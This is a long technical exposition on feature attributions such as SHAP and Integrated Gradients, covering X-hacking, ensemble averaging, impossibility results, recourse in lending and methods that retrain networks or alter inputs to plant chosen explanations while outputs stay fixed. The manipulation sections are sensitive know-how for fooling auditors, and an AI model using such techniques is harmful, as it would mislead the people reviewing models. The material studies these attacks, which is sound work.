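The experiment probably makes the search look easier than it would be against a careful reviewer. It judged whether models were "defensible" against a random forest with default settings, a low standard that may admit models clearly worse than the best available. It also computed SHAP values from only 50 background records and 100 test cases, and a search can exploit sampling error. To measure that kind of error, Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and redrew 50 background records 20 times. The order of 11% of feature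 pairs changed in more than a tenth of the runs.

How much an X-hacker can change the attributions depends on how redundant the features are. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could move credit between two features that carried the same information without losing accuracy, but the more the features differed, the less credit they could move. They couldn't do this with a feature whose information no other feature carried. As in the linear example, a search can change the model a lot only in directions where the error is nearly flat.

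"X Hacking: The Threat of Misguided AutoML" reports no confirmed cases of X-hacking, which means searching among accurate models for one that gives the attributions the analyst wants. To detect it, the paper suggests that a reviewer with the raw data run a similar search and compare the published attribution with those of the other accurate models. An extreme value would be suspicious but not proof, since an analyst could arrive at an unusual model honestly. Analysts could help prevent X-hacking by committing to a plan before seeing the results, provided the plan covers all the models and settings they might try.

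A lender might search for a model that gives the flagged postcode little weight and use it to make decisions. The attribution would be true of that model, and a regulator might even want the lender to choose a model that ignores postcode. But if the model relies on the branch instead, as in the earlier example, choosing it changes the explanation without helping the people the change was supposed to protect.

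### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy they call DASH, which trains $M$ models independently and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. The variance of this average is $1/M$ times the variance of a single model's value. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs of correlated features changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%.

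The number of models needed depends on how different the features are. If $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features' average attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, then keeping the order wrong no more than 5% of the time takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the two measures of cell size in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120. Averaging over 10 models did nothing for this pair, which still changed order 45% of the time, and averaging over 25 reduced the rate to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report no changes at all with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so this result says little about what 50 new models would give.

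Averaging alone also doesn't settle the order of two features that are exactly interchangeable. The gap between their averages shrinks as $M$ grows, but its sign still depends on chance. Caraker and colleagues prove that the averages are equal if each feature in a group is the first one chosen in the same number of models. An ordinary collection of models meets that condition only approximately, so in practice they use a statistical test and treat two features as tied if the gap divided by its standard error is below 1.96. Allowing ties gives up the total ranking, as the theorem requires.

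DASH also has the drawback that its explanation doesn't describe the model that makes the decisions. The lender keeps using its original model, and the other 24 exist only to produce the explanation. An applicant refused by a model with weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ would hear that both features mattered equally, which is a reasonable summary of the training procedure but the wrong account of this refusal. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the tie in notices to refused applicants, and recommend adding the single model's values, with a warning, when someone needs to debug that model. The average can also be manipulated, since whoever runs the training chooses which kinds of model to include.

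One way to reconnect the explanation to the decision is to deploy the whole ensemble and use its averaged output to make decisions. For gradients, Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values, the attribution of an average of several models is the average of their attributions, so the explanation and the decision come from the same model. Ley and colleagues tested this approach by training 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the initial weights. Ensembles gave more consistent explanations than single networks without losing accuracy, but simple ensembles needed many networks. Adding slightly perturbed copies of each network, and others from low-error paths between pairs of networks, improved on simple ensembles with the same number of trained networks by up to fivefold.

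### Reporting only what good models agree on

The alternative to averaging is to leave a pair of features unranked when good models order them differently. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge et al., 2021) takes this approach to find consensus among attributions across the Rashomon set. It ranks feature $j$ above feature $k$ only if every good model does, so the result is a partial order rather than a full ranking.

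Suppose the linear example has a third feature, uncorrelated with the other two and with a true weight of 0.3. With a tolerance of 1%, either of the first two features can have more weight than the other, so they stay unranked. But every model within the tolerance gives each of them more weight than the third, so both rank above it. These two rankings hold for any good model the lender might deploy, which is an advantage over averaging.

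The partial order leaves the remaining pairs unranked, even when a particular model clearly relies on one feature more than the other. If the lender's model has weights $(1.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, the first feature counts three times as much as the second in its decisions, but the partial order omits this. Caraker and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff for a related method that leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. When the correlation was 0.5, the order of the pairs it did rank changed 0.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for DASH, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

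The order also depends on the tolerance. If we allow models that are up to 2% worse than the best, instead of 1%, the weights can be about $(0.30, 1.68, 0.33)$. The third feature now has a slightly larger weight than the first, so the partial order no longer ranks either of the first two above it. A lender that didn't want to say that postcode matters more than savings could choose a tolerance loose enough to leave the two unranked.

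Nobody can compute the full Rashomon set for neural networks, so people train a sample of models and check those. Even if all 100 models in a sample agree, another good model may disagree, and a smaller sample is more likely to be unanimous. A lender could therefore also make a disputed order look unanimous by training too few models. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature appears among the most important ones across models, or how much its attribution varies. Those figures still depend on how the lender trained the sample, but they let a reader distinguish a pair of features whose order splits the models evenly from one where a single model in a hundred disagrees.

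## What an attribution can and cannot tell you about a model's behaviour

Even when the lender has one model, the method and baseline are agreed, and the computation is free of errors, an attribution may not tell a refused applicant what the model would do if something on the form changed. In the first section, two loan models had identical Integrated Gradients values, yet an applicant would have needed opposite advice under each. Bilodeau and colleagues, in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, prove that such pairs exist for every method that is both complete and linear, and that no way of interpreting the values solves this problem.

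### A test that sees only the attribution

Reading an attribution can be treated as a statistical test. The user picks a feature $j$ and a window around the input being explained, from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$, and wants to know how the output changes as the feature moves through that window. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test $h$ takes the attribution and returns the probability of rejecting the null. It can use any rule, from "reject if the attribution is positive" to something far more elaborate, but it has no access to the model.

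Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models for which the null is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Two numbers measure the quality of a test:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability that a test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when it is false. Each is measured on the model in the relevant group for which the test does worst. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A test that ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $q$ has sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1 - q$, so its scores add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing, which includes always giving the same answer.

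The argument needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The class of models must include piecewise linear functions, which are straight pieces joined end to end. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units can represent these. The baseline must also sometimes give the feature a value outside the window.

Two results follow. For any local behaviour and any attribution, the class contains a model that has both. And for every test,

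$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no test can guarantee better results than guessing.

### Two curves that meet at both ends

One feature is enough to see why. Say the feature is an applicant's existing debt, in tens of thousands of pounds. The applicant has none, so the input is 0, and the baseline applicant owes £20,000, so the baseline is 2. Here are two possible scores:

$$f_{\uparrow}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - x & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_{\downarrow}(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x.$$

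Near 0, the first model's output rises and the second's falls, but both equal 0 at the input and $-1$ at the baseline. With only one feature, completeness gives that feature the whole difference, $0 - (-1) = 1$. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and any other complete method therefore return 1 for both models.

A test that receives the number 1 can't distinguish the two models, so it must reject "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is then correct with probability $q$ for $f_{\downarrow}$ and $1 - q$ for $f_{\uparrow}$. Since sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, they are at most $q$ and $1 - q$ respectively, and their sum is at most 1.

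There is nothing special about an attribution of 1. Take a piecewise linear bump $b(x)$ that is zero throughout the window and has a non-zero average $m$ over the baseline. Adding $t$ copies of it to a model leaves the local behaviour as it was and lowers the attribution by $tm$. To move an attribution from $\phi$ to any target $a$, set

$$t = \frac{\phi - a}{m}.$$

For example, a bump with height 1 at the baseline and $t = 6$ changes the attribution of $f_{\uparrow}$ from 1 to $-5$, while the score still rises near 0 as before. This needs the second assumption, because if the baseline never left the window, the bump's average would be zero and there would be nothing to adjust.

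The construction can require extreme outputs. If only 1% of the baseline population falls outside the window, and the model outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, changing its outputs outside the window moves the average, and therefore the attribution, by at most 0.01. So the theorem matters most when the baseline is far from the input relative to the size of the window. This is usual in lending, where people compare an applicant with a whole population but the applicant wants to know the effect of a modest change.

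With several features, linearity does the remaining work. Build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Linearity scores each feature from its own function alone, and completeness then fixes the score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Each feature is now a separate one-feature problem, and the bump trick works on each. Any combination of local behaviours is compatible with any list of attributions, so including the other features' scores doesn't improve the test.

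The counterexamples are additive, with no interactions between features, which is perhaps surprising because additive models are supposed to be easy to explain. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes additive models as the prime example of a class on which SHAP should count as successful, since its values recover each feature's own function in the sense of the formula above. That is true, but the formula gives the height of one feature's curve at one point, relative to the curve's average, while the applicant wants to know the curve's slope.

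### Recourse and spurious features

Under both debt models, the applicant gets one point of credit for having no debt. If the lender uses $f_{\uparrow}$, borrowing £5,000 would raise the score by half a point, perhaps because it establishes a credit history. Under $f_{\downarrow}$ it would lower the score by a quarter of a point. The attribution gives no hint as to which is the case. (Recourse also conflicts with keeping explanations stable, which comes up in the next section.)

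Bilodeau and colleagues also consider checking for spurious features, such as a watermark in an image that a classifier should not be using. The null hypothesis is now that the output stays constant as the feature moves through the window, and the alternative is that it varies. Two more curves, with the input still at 0 and the baseline at 2, illustrate the problem. The first is flat while the feature goes from 0 to 1, then falls to $-1$ at the baseline. Its attribution is 1, although small changes to the feature near the input do nothing. The second has an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0 at the baseline. Its attribution is 0, although the output changes one for one with the feature near the input. So you cannot infer from a zero or non-zero score whether the model responds to the feature locally. The clinical-trial study mentioned in the first section relied on such an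 inference when it read near-zero Shapley values as no effect.

### What happens with ordinary models

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often a test fails. One model on which the test fails is enough to lower its guaranteed performance for a whole class, even if it works on all the others.

How often the sign of an attribution gives the wrong direction depends on which models one thinks likely. Suppose the model is $c_1 x + c_2 x^2 + \dots + c_n x^n$ with independent, standard normal coefficients, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The attribution is $\sum c_k$ and the slope at the input is $\sum k\,c_k$. These are two normal variables with correlation

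$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{3(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}},$$

and their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. That is about 10% for quadratics, and it stays below one in six however high the degree. Someone who had good reason to believe that models were drawn in this way could learn quite a lot from the sign. The difficulty is that users rarely have any such reason.

Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data, calculated SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for various features, and compared these with how the network's output changed when a feature varied. For recourse, they checked whether the output rose or fell, and for spurious features, whether it stayed flat. They then plotted the sensitivity and specificity that tests based on the attributions could reach. The points lay close to the diagonal on which the two add up to 1, for instance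 for recourse on a wine-quality dataset and for spurious features on CIFAR-10.

The theorem can hold for a class in which most models are harmless, but these tests did little better than guessing on ordinary trained networks that nobody had designed to mislead.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. If the output rises with a feature in 90% of cases, always answering "rising" is right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The tests were often more than 50% accurate because of this kind of imbalance, but they did no better than guessing that took it into account.

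### What the theorem leaves alone

An attribution method can be both complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP are. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that such a method, without further knowledge of the model, cannot guarantee conclusions about the model's local behaviour that are better than guessing.

An attribution can tell the user much more if they already know something about the model. If they know that the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline gives the exact coefficient. If they know only that the output never changes direction as a feature increases, a non-zero attribution still gives the direction, because every step from the baseline towards the input pushes the output the same way. The loan model $\min(x_1, x_2) - x_3$ is of this kind. The applicant had £7,000 more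 in savings than the baseline applicant, and savings had an attribution of $+1.4$, so more savings can only help or do nothing. The attribution doesn't show that more savings would do nothing for this applicant, whose income is the smaller of the two amounts.

The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they give credit to a duplicate feature that the model doesn't use and so aren't linear in the required sense. Switching to them does little to avoid the problem, since they equal the interventional values whenever the features are independent. Changing from one axiomatic method to another doesn't help either, because all complete and linear methods give the same numbers on an additive model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the usual axioms tend to make methods produce similar attributions.

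Some researchers have responded by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method whose scores need not add up to the prediction. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns an order of importance for the internal components of a language model, and gives two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to it. The first is that adding a constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so the axioms don't constrain it. This reason is weak on its own, because ranking features by their SHAP values also produces an ordering, and a test that uses only the ranking has less information than one that uses the values. The second reason is better. It is that the user states the task as a loss function, and the method learns the ordering that does best on it. Bilodeau and colleagues had called for methods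 that optimize the task directly. However, an ordering learned for one loss function is evidence only about that loss function.

### When the gradient is enough

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, and it can succeed if the task is local enough. A smooth function is almost straight close to the input, so the slope at the input gives the direction of change nearby. At 0, the gradient of $f_{\uparrow}$ is 1 and the gradient of $f_{\downarrow}$ is $-0.5$, which correctly distinguishes them for small amounts of debt. The gradient of $f_{\uparrow}$ is misleading for an applicant considering borrowing £20,000, because the score has dropped by one point by then.

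The user must also be able to choose one window width that works for every model in the class, without knowing which model they have. Every smooth function is nearly straight in some window, but the width of that window depends on the function. Suppose the slope can change by at most $\beta$ for each unit the feature moves. If the slope at the input is $s$, it keeps its sign for a distance of at least $|s|/\beta$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, that distance is 0.1, and the output at the end of it is between 0.05 and 0.15 higher than at the input. If $\beta$ has no limit, no positive distance is guaranteed for every model in the class.

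Günther and colleagues turn this into a general theory. They describe the user's background knowledge as a class of models. Learning the prediction at one input rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for large enough random samples of inputs, it has a positive probability of reducing the number of patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on the sample. If the explanation is uninformative, any certain conclusion the user can draw about any finite sample already followed from the prediction alone.

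By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't change this, because a function can still bend sharply right next to the input. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is the same condition needed to choose a window in advance.

SHAP follows the same pattern on decision trees, where it is informative if tree depth is limited but not if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. The interventional SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn point almost never shares an exact value with the input. A deep enough tree can therefore have a tiny leaf around every point in a sample, with arbitrary outputs on those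 leaves, and keep the SHAP values unchanged. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot do this for a large enough sample.

The limit is not very restrictive in practice. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and a boosted model that sums 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree up to 600 levels deep. An explanation also counts as "informative" if it rules out even a few behaviours in a small neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call this necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation, and they advise giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. For example, a gradient with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes supports a definite conclusion about nearby inputs.

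### Whether more explanations help

Even explanations for many inputs do not determine what a model from a rich class does on other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results for gradients and SHAP hold for any finite number of explanations, because such a model can match each one by changing its outputs on an arbitrarily small region. For an additive model, each SHAP value gives the height of one curve at one point, but if the model class is rich, the curve can still take any shape between the plotted points. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are very probable instead of certain.

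Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove a feature that affects the model's output. In its example, the data lie on a ring and the function's output clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because the function's outputs off the ring, where there are no real data to constrain them, cancel the feature's contribution.

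Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that every value of one feature can occur with every value of another. If the feature's SHAP value is zero on all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on it there. With two features, the proof is short. Write $\bar f_2(x_2)$ for the average output when $x_2$ is fixed and $x_1$ varies, $\bar f_1(x_1)$ for the reverse, and $\bar f$ for the overall average. The SHAP value of the first feature is

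$$\phi_1(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - \bar f_2(x_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar f_1(x_1) - \bar f\,\big].$$

Suppose this expression is zero everywhere. Averaging it over $x_2$ turns the first bracket into a copy of the second, so the second bracket, $\bar f_1(x_1) - \bar f$, must be zero. The first bracket must then be zero too, so $f(x_1, x_2) = \bar f_2(x_2)$, which doesn't depend on $x_1$. The averaging step uses every combination of the two features, but most of them are missing from the ring.

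Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend this result from values of exactly zero to small values. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature changes the model's outputs little on average. They prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values, and that guarantee holds even if the approximation is inaccurate.

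Unlike the applicant's problem, this concerns averages and works in one direction only. A feature that matters greatly to one applicant in ten thousand can still have a tiny importance score. A feature can also look important without being needed, because shuffled data contain impossible people. If the feature affects only their scores, an analyst could discard it without affecting anyone real.

### Asking the model directly

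Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model to find out. If the refused applicant asks whether another £10,000 of income would be enough, you can find out by running the model once with the higher income, without choosing a baseline.

Vaguer questions take more evaluations. To check whether a feature matters anywhere in a window, run the model at random points in the window and report that it does if any output differs from the original. If the output is constant, the test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on how narrow a change could be. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in the window, which extends $\delta$ to either side, it differs from the original by $\varepsilon$. It must then differ by some amount at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$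 away. If that whole interval lies inside the window, a random point falls in it with probability $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ random points catch the change with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, five evaluations at random points detect the change more than 90% of the time. If the change is greatest at the edge of the window, half of the interval lies outside the window, and reaching 90% takes 11 evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form, in which the chance of missing a change shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations. For a single feature, chosen points can work better than random ones. Here, two evaluations, one 0.7 below the input and one 0.7 above it, always detect the change.

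The number of evaluations needed grows quickly when features can vary together. Suppose ten features each move within the same window, and the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest single move. The chance that one random point detects the change is now $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, so a 90% chance of detecting it takes about 22,000 evaluations. If the change is greatest at a corner of the region, the chance per point falls to $0.2^{10}$, and the same 90% chance takes about 22 million evaluations. An evenly spaced grid of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points would detect the change for certain in either case, but a grid for 30 features would need about 200 trillion points. Checking each feature separately takes far fewer evaluations, but it misses a model whose output changes only when two features change at once.

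All of these numbers depend on knowing $L$. Without a limit on how fast the output can change, no finite number of evaluations could rule out a narrow spike between the tested points. The same sort of knowledge makes gradients informative. The advantage of direct queries is that each answer is true of the model at the point tested, whatever the user assumes about its behaviour elsewhere.

### A trial on lending data

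Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, cite the theorem and apply the direct approach to loan refusals. For each feature, they list the changes an applicant could make and calculate the share that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Cutting the number of loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but cutting it to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

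They compared these scores with the usual practice of sending a refused applicant the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table shows their results for logistic regression on three public lending datasets, as percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | No single change leads to approval | SHAP lists no feature that works | LIME lists no feature that works |
|---|---|---|---|
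| FICO home-equity loans | 59.0 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| German credit | 25.8 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 |

The first column is a minimum for the other two, because no list of features could help the applicants it counts. In the FICO data, 41% of refused applicants could have been approved if one feature had been different. SHAP listed such a feature for a little over half of that 41%, and LIME for fewer than one in five.

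Bilodeau's theorem doesn't explain these failures. Logistic regression is linear apart from a final order-preserving transformation, so increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction, and the attributions get that direction right. They fail because they measure how much a feature contributes relative to the average applicant, not whether changing it would lift this applicant over the threshold. A feature that contributes a lot may be impossible to change, or changing it alone may not be enough. Excluding features that nobody can change reduced SHAP's failure rate on the FICO data only from 77.3% to 70.3%.

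The behaviour that the theorem exploits also appeared in boosted trees. On a version of the third dataset with continuous features, one applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change to income that would have won approval was a reduction of at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at any level up to about 50% or between about 65% and 68%, but not between 50% and 65%. Cheon and colleagues tested 500 possible changes to each changeable feature for each of 23,459 refused applicants. If none of the 500 works, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would, but they could still miss a range like the second applicant's if it is narrow enough.

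A list of the features that could change the decision is also incomplete advice, because it omits how far to change them. If the second applicant learned only that credit use mattered and cut it to 55%, the lender would refuse them again, although a cut to 66% would have been enough. The queries that produced the list already contain those thresholds, so the lender could report them without running more.

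## How an optimizer changes an attribution while holding outputs fixed

A lender who tries different baselines or retrains the model can pick only from the attributions that turn up. An optimizer can aim for a particular one. It minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|h_{\text{new}} - h^t\|^2.$$

$g$ is the outputs that people check, $h$ is the attribution, and $h^t$ is the attribution the manipulator wants. The first term penalizes changes in the outputs, the second penalizes differences between $h$ and $h^t$, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight.

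The optimizer can search over the model's weights or over the input. A developer can change the weights, which alters the attributions of every input at once. Someone who submits an image to another person's model can change only that image and has to repeat the search for each new one.

### Weight changes that leave the outputs alone

Suppose a network has $p$ weights and someone checks $K$ outputs on each of $n$ inputs, or $nK$ numbers in all. Let $J$ be the $nK \times p$ Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these numbers with respect to the weights. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the outputs by about $J\delta$, so if $J\delta = 0$, the outputs stay the same to first order. The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of $J$, which has at least $p - nK$ dimensions.

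Now take one entry of an attribution, such as the score of one pixel in one image, and let $b$ be the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. We can split $b$ into a part $b_\parallel$ that is a combination of the rows of $J$ and a part $b_\perp$ that is perpendicular to all of them. Since $J b_\perp = 0$, the outputs hold still if we change the weights by $\delta = t\,b_\perp$. The attribution changes by

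$$b \cdot \delta = t\,\|b_\perp\|^2.$$

So the entry moves unless $b_\perp = 0$, which happens only if $b$ is a linear combination of the rows of $J$ (that is, lies in its row space). In that case, every weight change that preserves the outputs to first order also preserves the attribution.

The bank that scored applicants on gender, income and taxes is an example of both cases. Its score is linear, so the rows of $J$ are the applicants' data and the gradient is the list of weights. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the null space consists of the multiples of $(0, 0.4, -1)$. Moving in this direction changes the weights on income and taxes, so the bank can set one of them to any value. The weight on gender can't change, because subtracting a woman's row from the row of a man with the same income gives $(2, 0, 0)$, which means the derivatives of that weight, $(1, 0, 0)$, lie in the row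 space.

A neural network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so a step of length $t$ in the null space still changes them by an amount proportional to $t^2$. A hundred steps, each a hundredth as long, cover the same distance with about a hundredth of the output error, provided the manipulator recalculates the null space before each step. In practice, the first term of the objective keeps the error small by moving the outputs back toward their original values whenever they drift.

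### Counting weights against outputs

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which gives 500,000 outputs to preserve. VGG16, a standard image network, has about 15 million weights in its usual version for images of this size. The null space therefore has at least 14.5 million dimensions, whatever values the weights have. Preserving the outputs on the 10,000 test images as well would remove at most another 100,000 dimensions.

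The same count can't establish whether $J$ has a null space for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, or 1.28 billion outputs. ResNet50, a common network for this dataset, has about 25.6 million weights, one for every 50 outputs. The rows of $J$ could be varied enough to leave no null space, or they could repeat one another enough to leave a large one. Determining which is true would require a calculation on the actual network.

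A null space also doesn't guarantee that attributions can move. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. If we double such a unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function, with the same gradients. The CIFAR-10 network has only a few thousand rescalings of this kind, so they account for little of its 14.5 million dimensions, but this count doesn't rule out other directions that also leave attributions unchanged.

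The number of weights also limits the manipulator. The gradient for one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so fixing the gradients of all 50,000 training images would mean satisfying about 154 million equations with 15 million weights. There is no general guarantee that a network can match a chosen attribution on every image, even approximately, so whether it can must be tested by experiment.

The ImageNet count matters much less to someone who checks only accuracy. The average training loss is a single number whose derivative is zero in every direction at a minimum, so any small change to the weights there leaves the loss the same to first order.

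### Retraining networks to show a chosen picture

In 2020, Anders and colleagues used the two-term objective to approximate the manipulated models whose existence follows from their extension theorem. They used two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10. The target attribution for every image was a picture of the number 42. They took an ordinary trained network and continued training it until its attributions resembled the target.

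The manipulated attributions had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical pictures. They matched the target this closely across the whole FashionMNIST test set, which was not used in the optimization. In the displayed examples, one manipulated network showed the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so switching between these methods would not have exposed the manipulation.

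Anders and colleagues summarize the manipulation's effect on the model as a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent and a mean squared error in the output probabilities on the order of 0.001. These figures fit the two simpler datasets. The ranges below cover four attribution methods.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Mean squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 98.84–98.96 | 0.0011–0.0013 |
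| FashionMNIST | 94.72 | 94.48–94.68 | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 91.53–92.08 | 0.0065–0.0093 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points and the output error was several times larger than the summary suggests. An auditor who had the original network's probabilities could probably distinguish the manipulated network from the original, but one who had only the manipulated network would see an unremarkable accuracy of about 92%. Projected gradients kept the advantage described earlier when Anders and colleagues strengthened the attack on them by raising $\gamma$ from 4 to 9.

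A year earlier, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had manipulated three networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The first term of their objective is the ordinary classification loss, which preserves accuracy but lets individual outputs change. They tried several second terms. One made the heatmap highlight the frame of the image whatever the image showed, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest, and a third moved the heatmap's centre away from its original position.

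Heo and colleagues attacked two methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 validation images on which the manipulation succeeded, judged by thresholds they set themselves.

| Goal | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
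| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Suppress the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Suppress the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |

The largest fall in accuracy was 3.1 percentage points, from 76.1% to 73.0% for ResNet50. This is a net figure, so the share of images whose predicted class changed could be higher. The LRP results are for heatmaps drawn at a late layer, which Heo and colleagues found easier to manipulate than those drawn at the input.

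They also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, using composite pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. The manipulation was meant to make the heatmap for "elephant" highlight the fire engine, and vice versa. With LRP on VGG19 this worked for about 95% of 200 test pictures, but on DenseNet121 it almost never worked. Manipulating LRP often disturbed Grad-CAM too, but manipulating Grad-CAM usually had less effect on LRP, so a second method sometimes gives an accurate explanation and sometimes repeats the false one.

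Heo and colleagues found good evidence that a manipulated network still used much the same pixels as before. This matters because the new heatmaps would be correct if the retrained networks really did rely on the frame of the image. They tested a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to suppress the top pixels in its heatmap. They disturbed the pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the prediction weakened. When they took the order from the original network's heatmap, the manipulated network's predictions weakened almost exactly as the original's had. When they took it from the manipulated heatmap, the predictions weakened more slowly than with a random order. The test is indirect, because disturbed images are off-data inputs.

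Adding random noise to the weights didn't undo the manipulation, and adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to cause errors, didn't prevent it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, was much harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false heatmap lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10%.

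The same trade-off appears in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Some systems also combine the parties' explanations. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes an attack in which dishonest participants submit false summaries of their explanations. Their objective rewards a large shift in the shared explanation and penalizes any loss of accuracy, so that simple filters don't catch them. They don't need to control the shared model's weights.

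### Changing the image and leaving the model alone

An input can also be close to a point where the attribution switches. In the loan model $\min(x_1, x_2) - x_3$, an applicant from outside the flagged postcode with £20,000 of income and £2,010 of savings has $x = (2.00, 2.01, 0)$. Because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, the gradient is $(1, 0, -1)$. If the applicant instead reports £100 more income and £10 less savings, $x$ becomes $(2.01, 2.00, 0)$. The score is still 2.00, but the gradient is now $(0, 1, -1)$, so all the credit has moved from income to savings.

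Sarpong and Commey explain that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear in the input, so its gradient is piecewise constant. The network has many boundaries between pieces, and a small step across one barely changes the prediction but makes the gradient jump.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for image changes that exploit this, using the same two terms as above but holding the network fixed. An image of the size they used has 150,528 colour values and the network has 1,000 outputs, so the image can change in many ways without changing the outputs.

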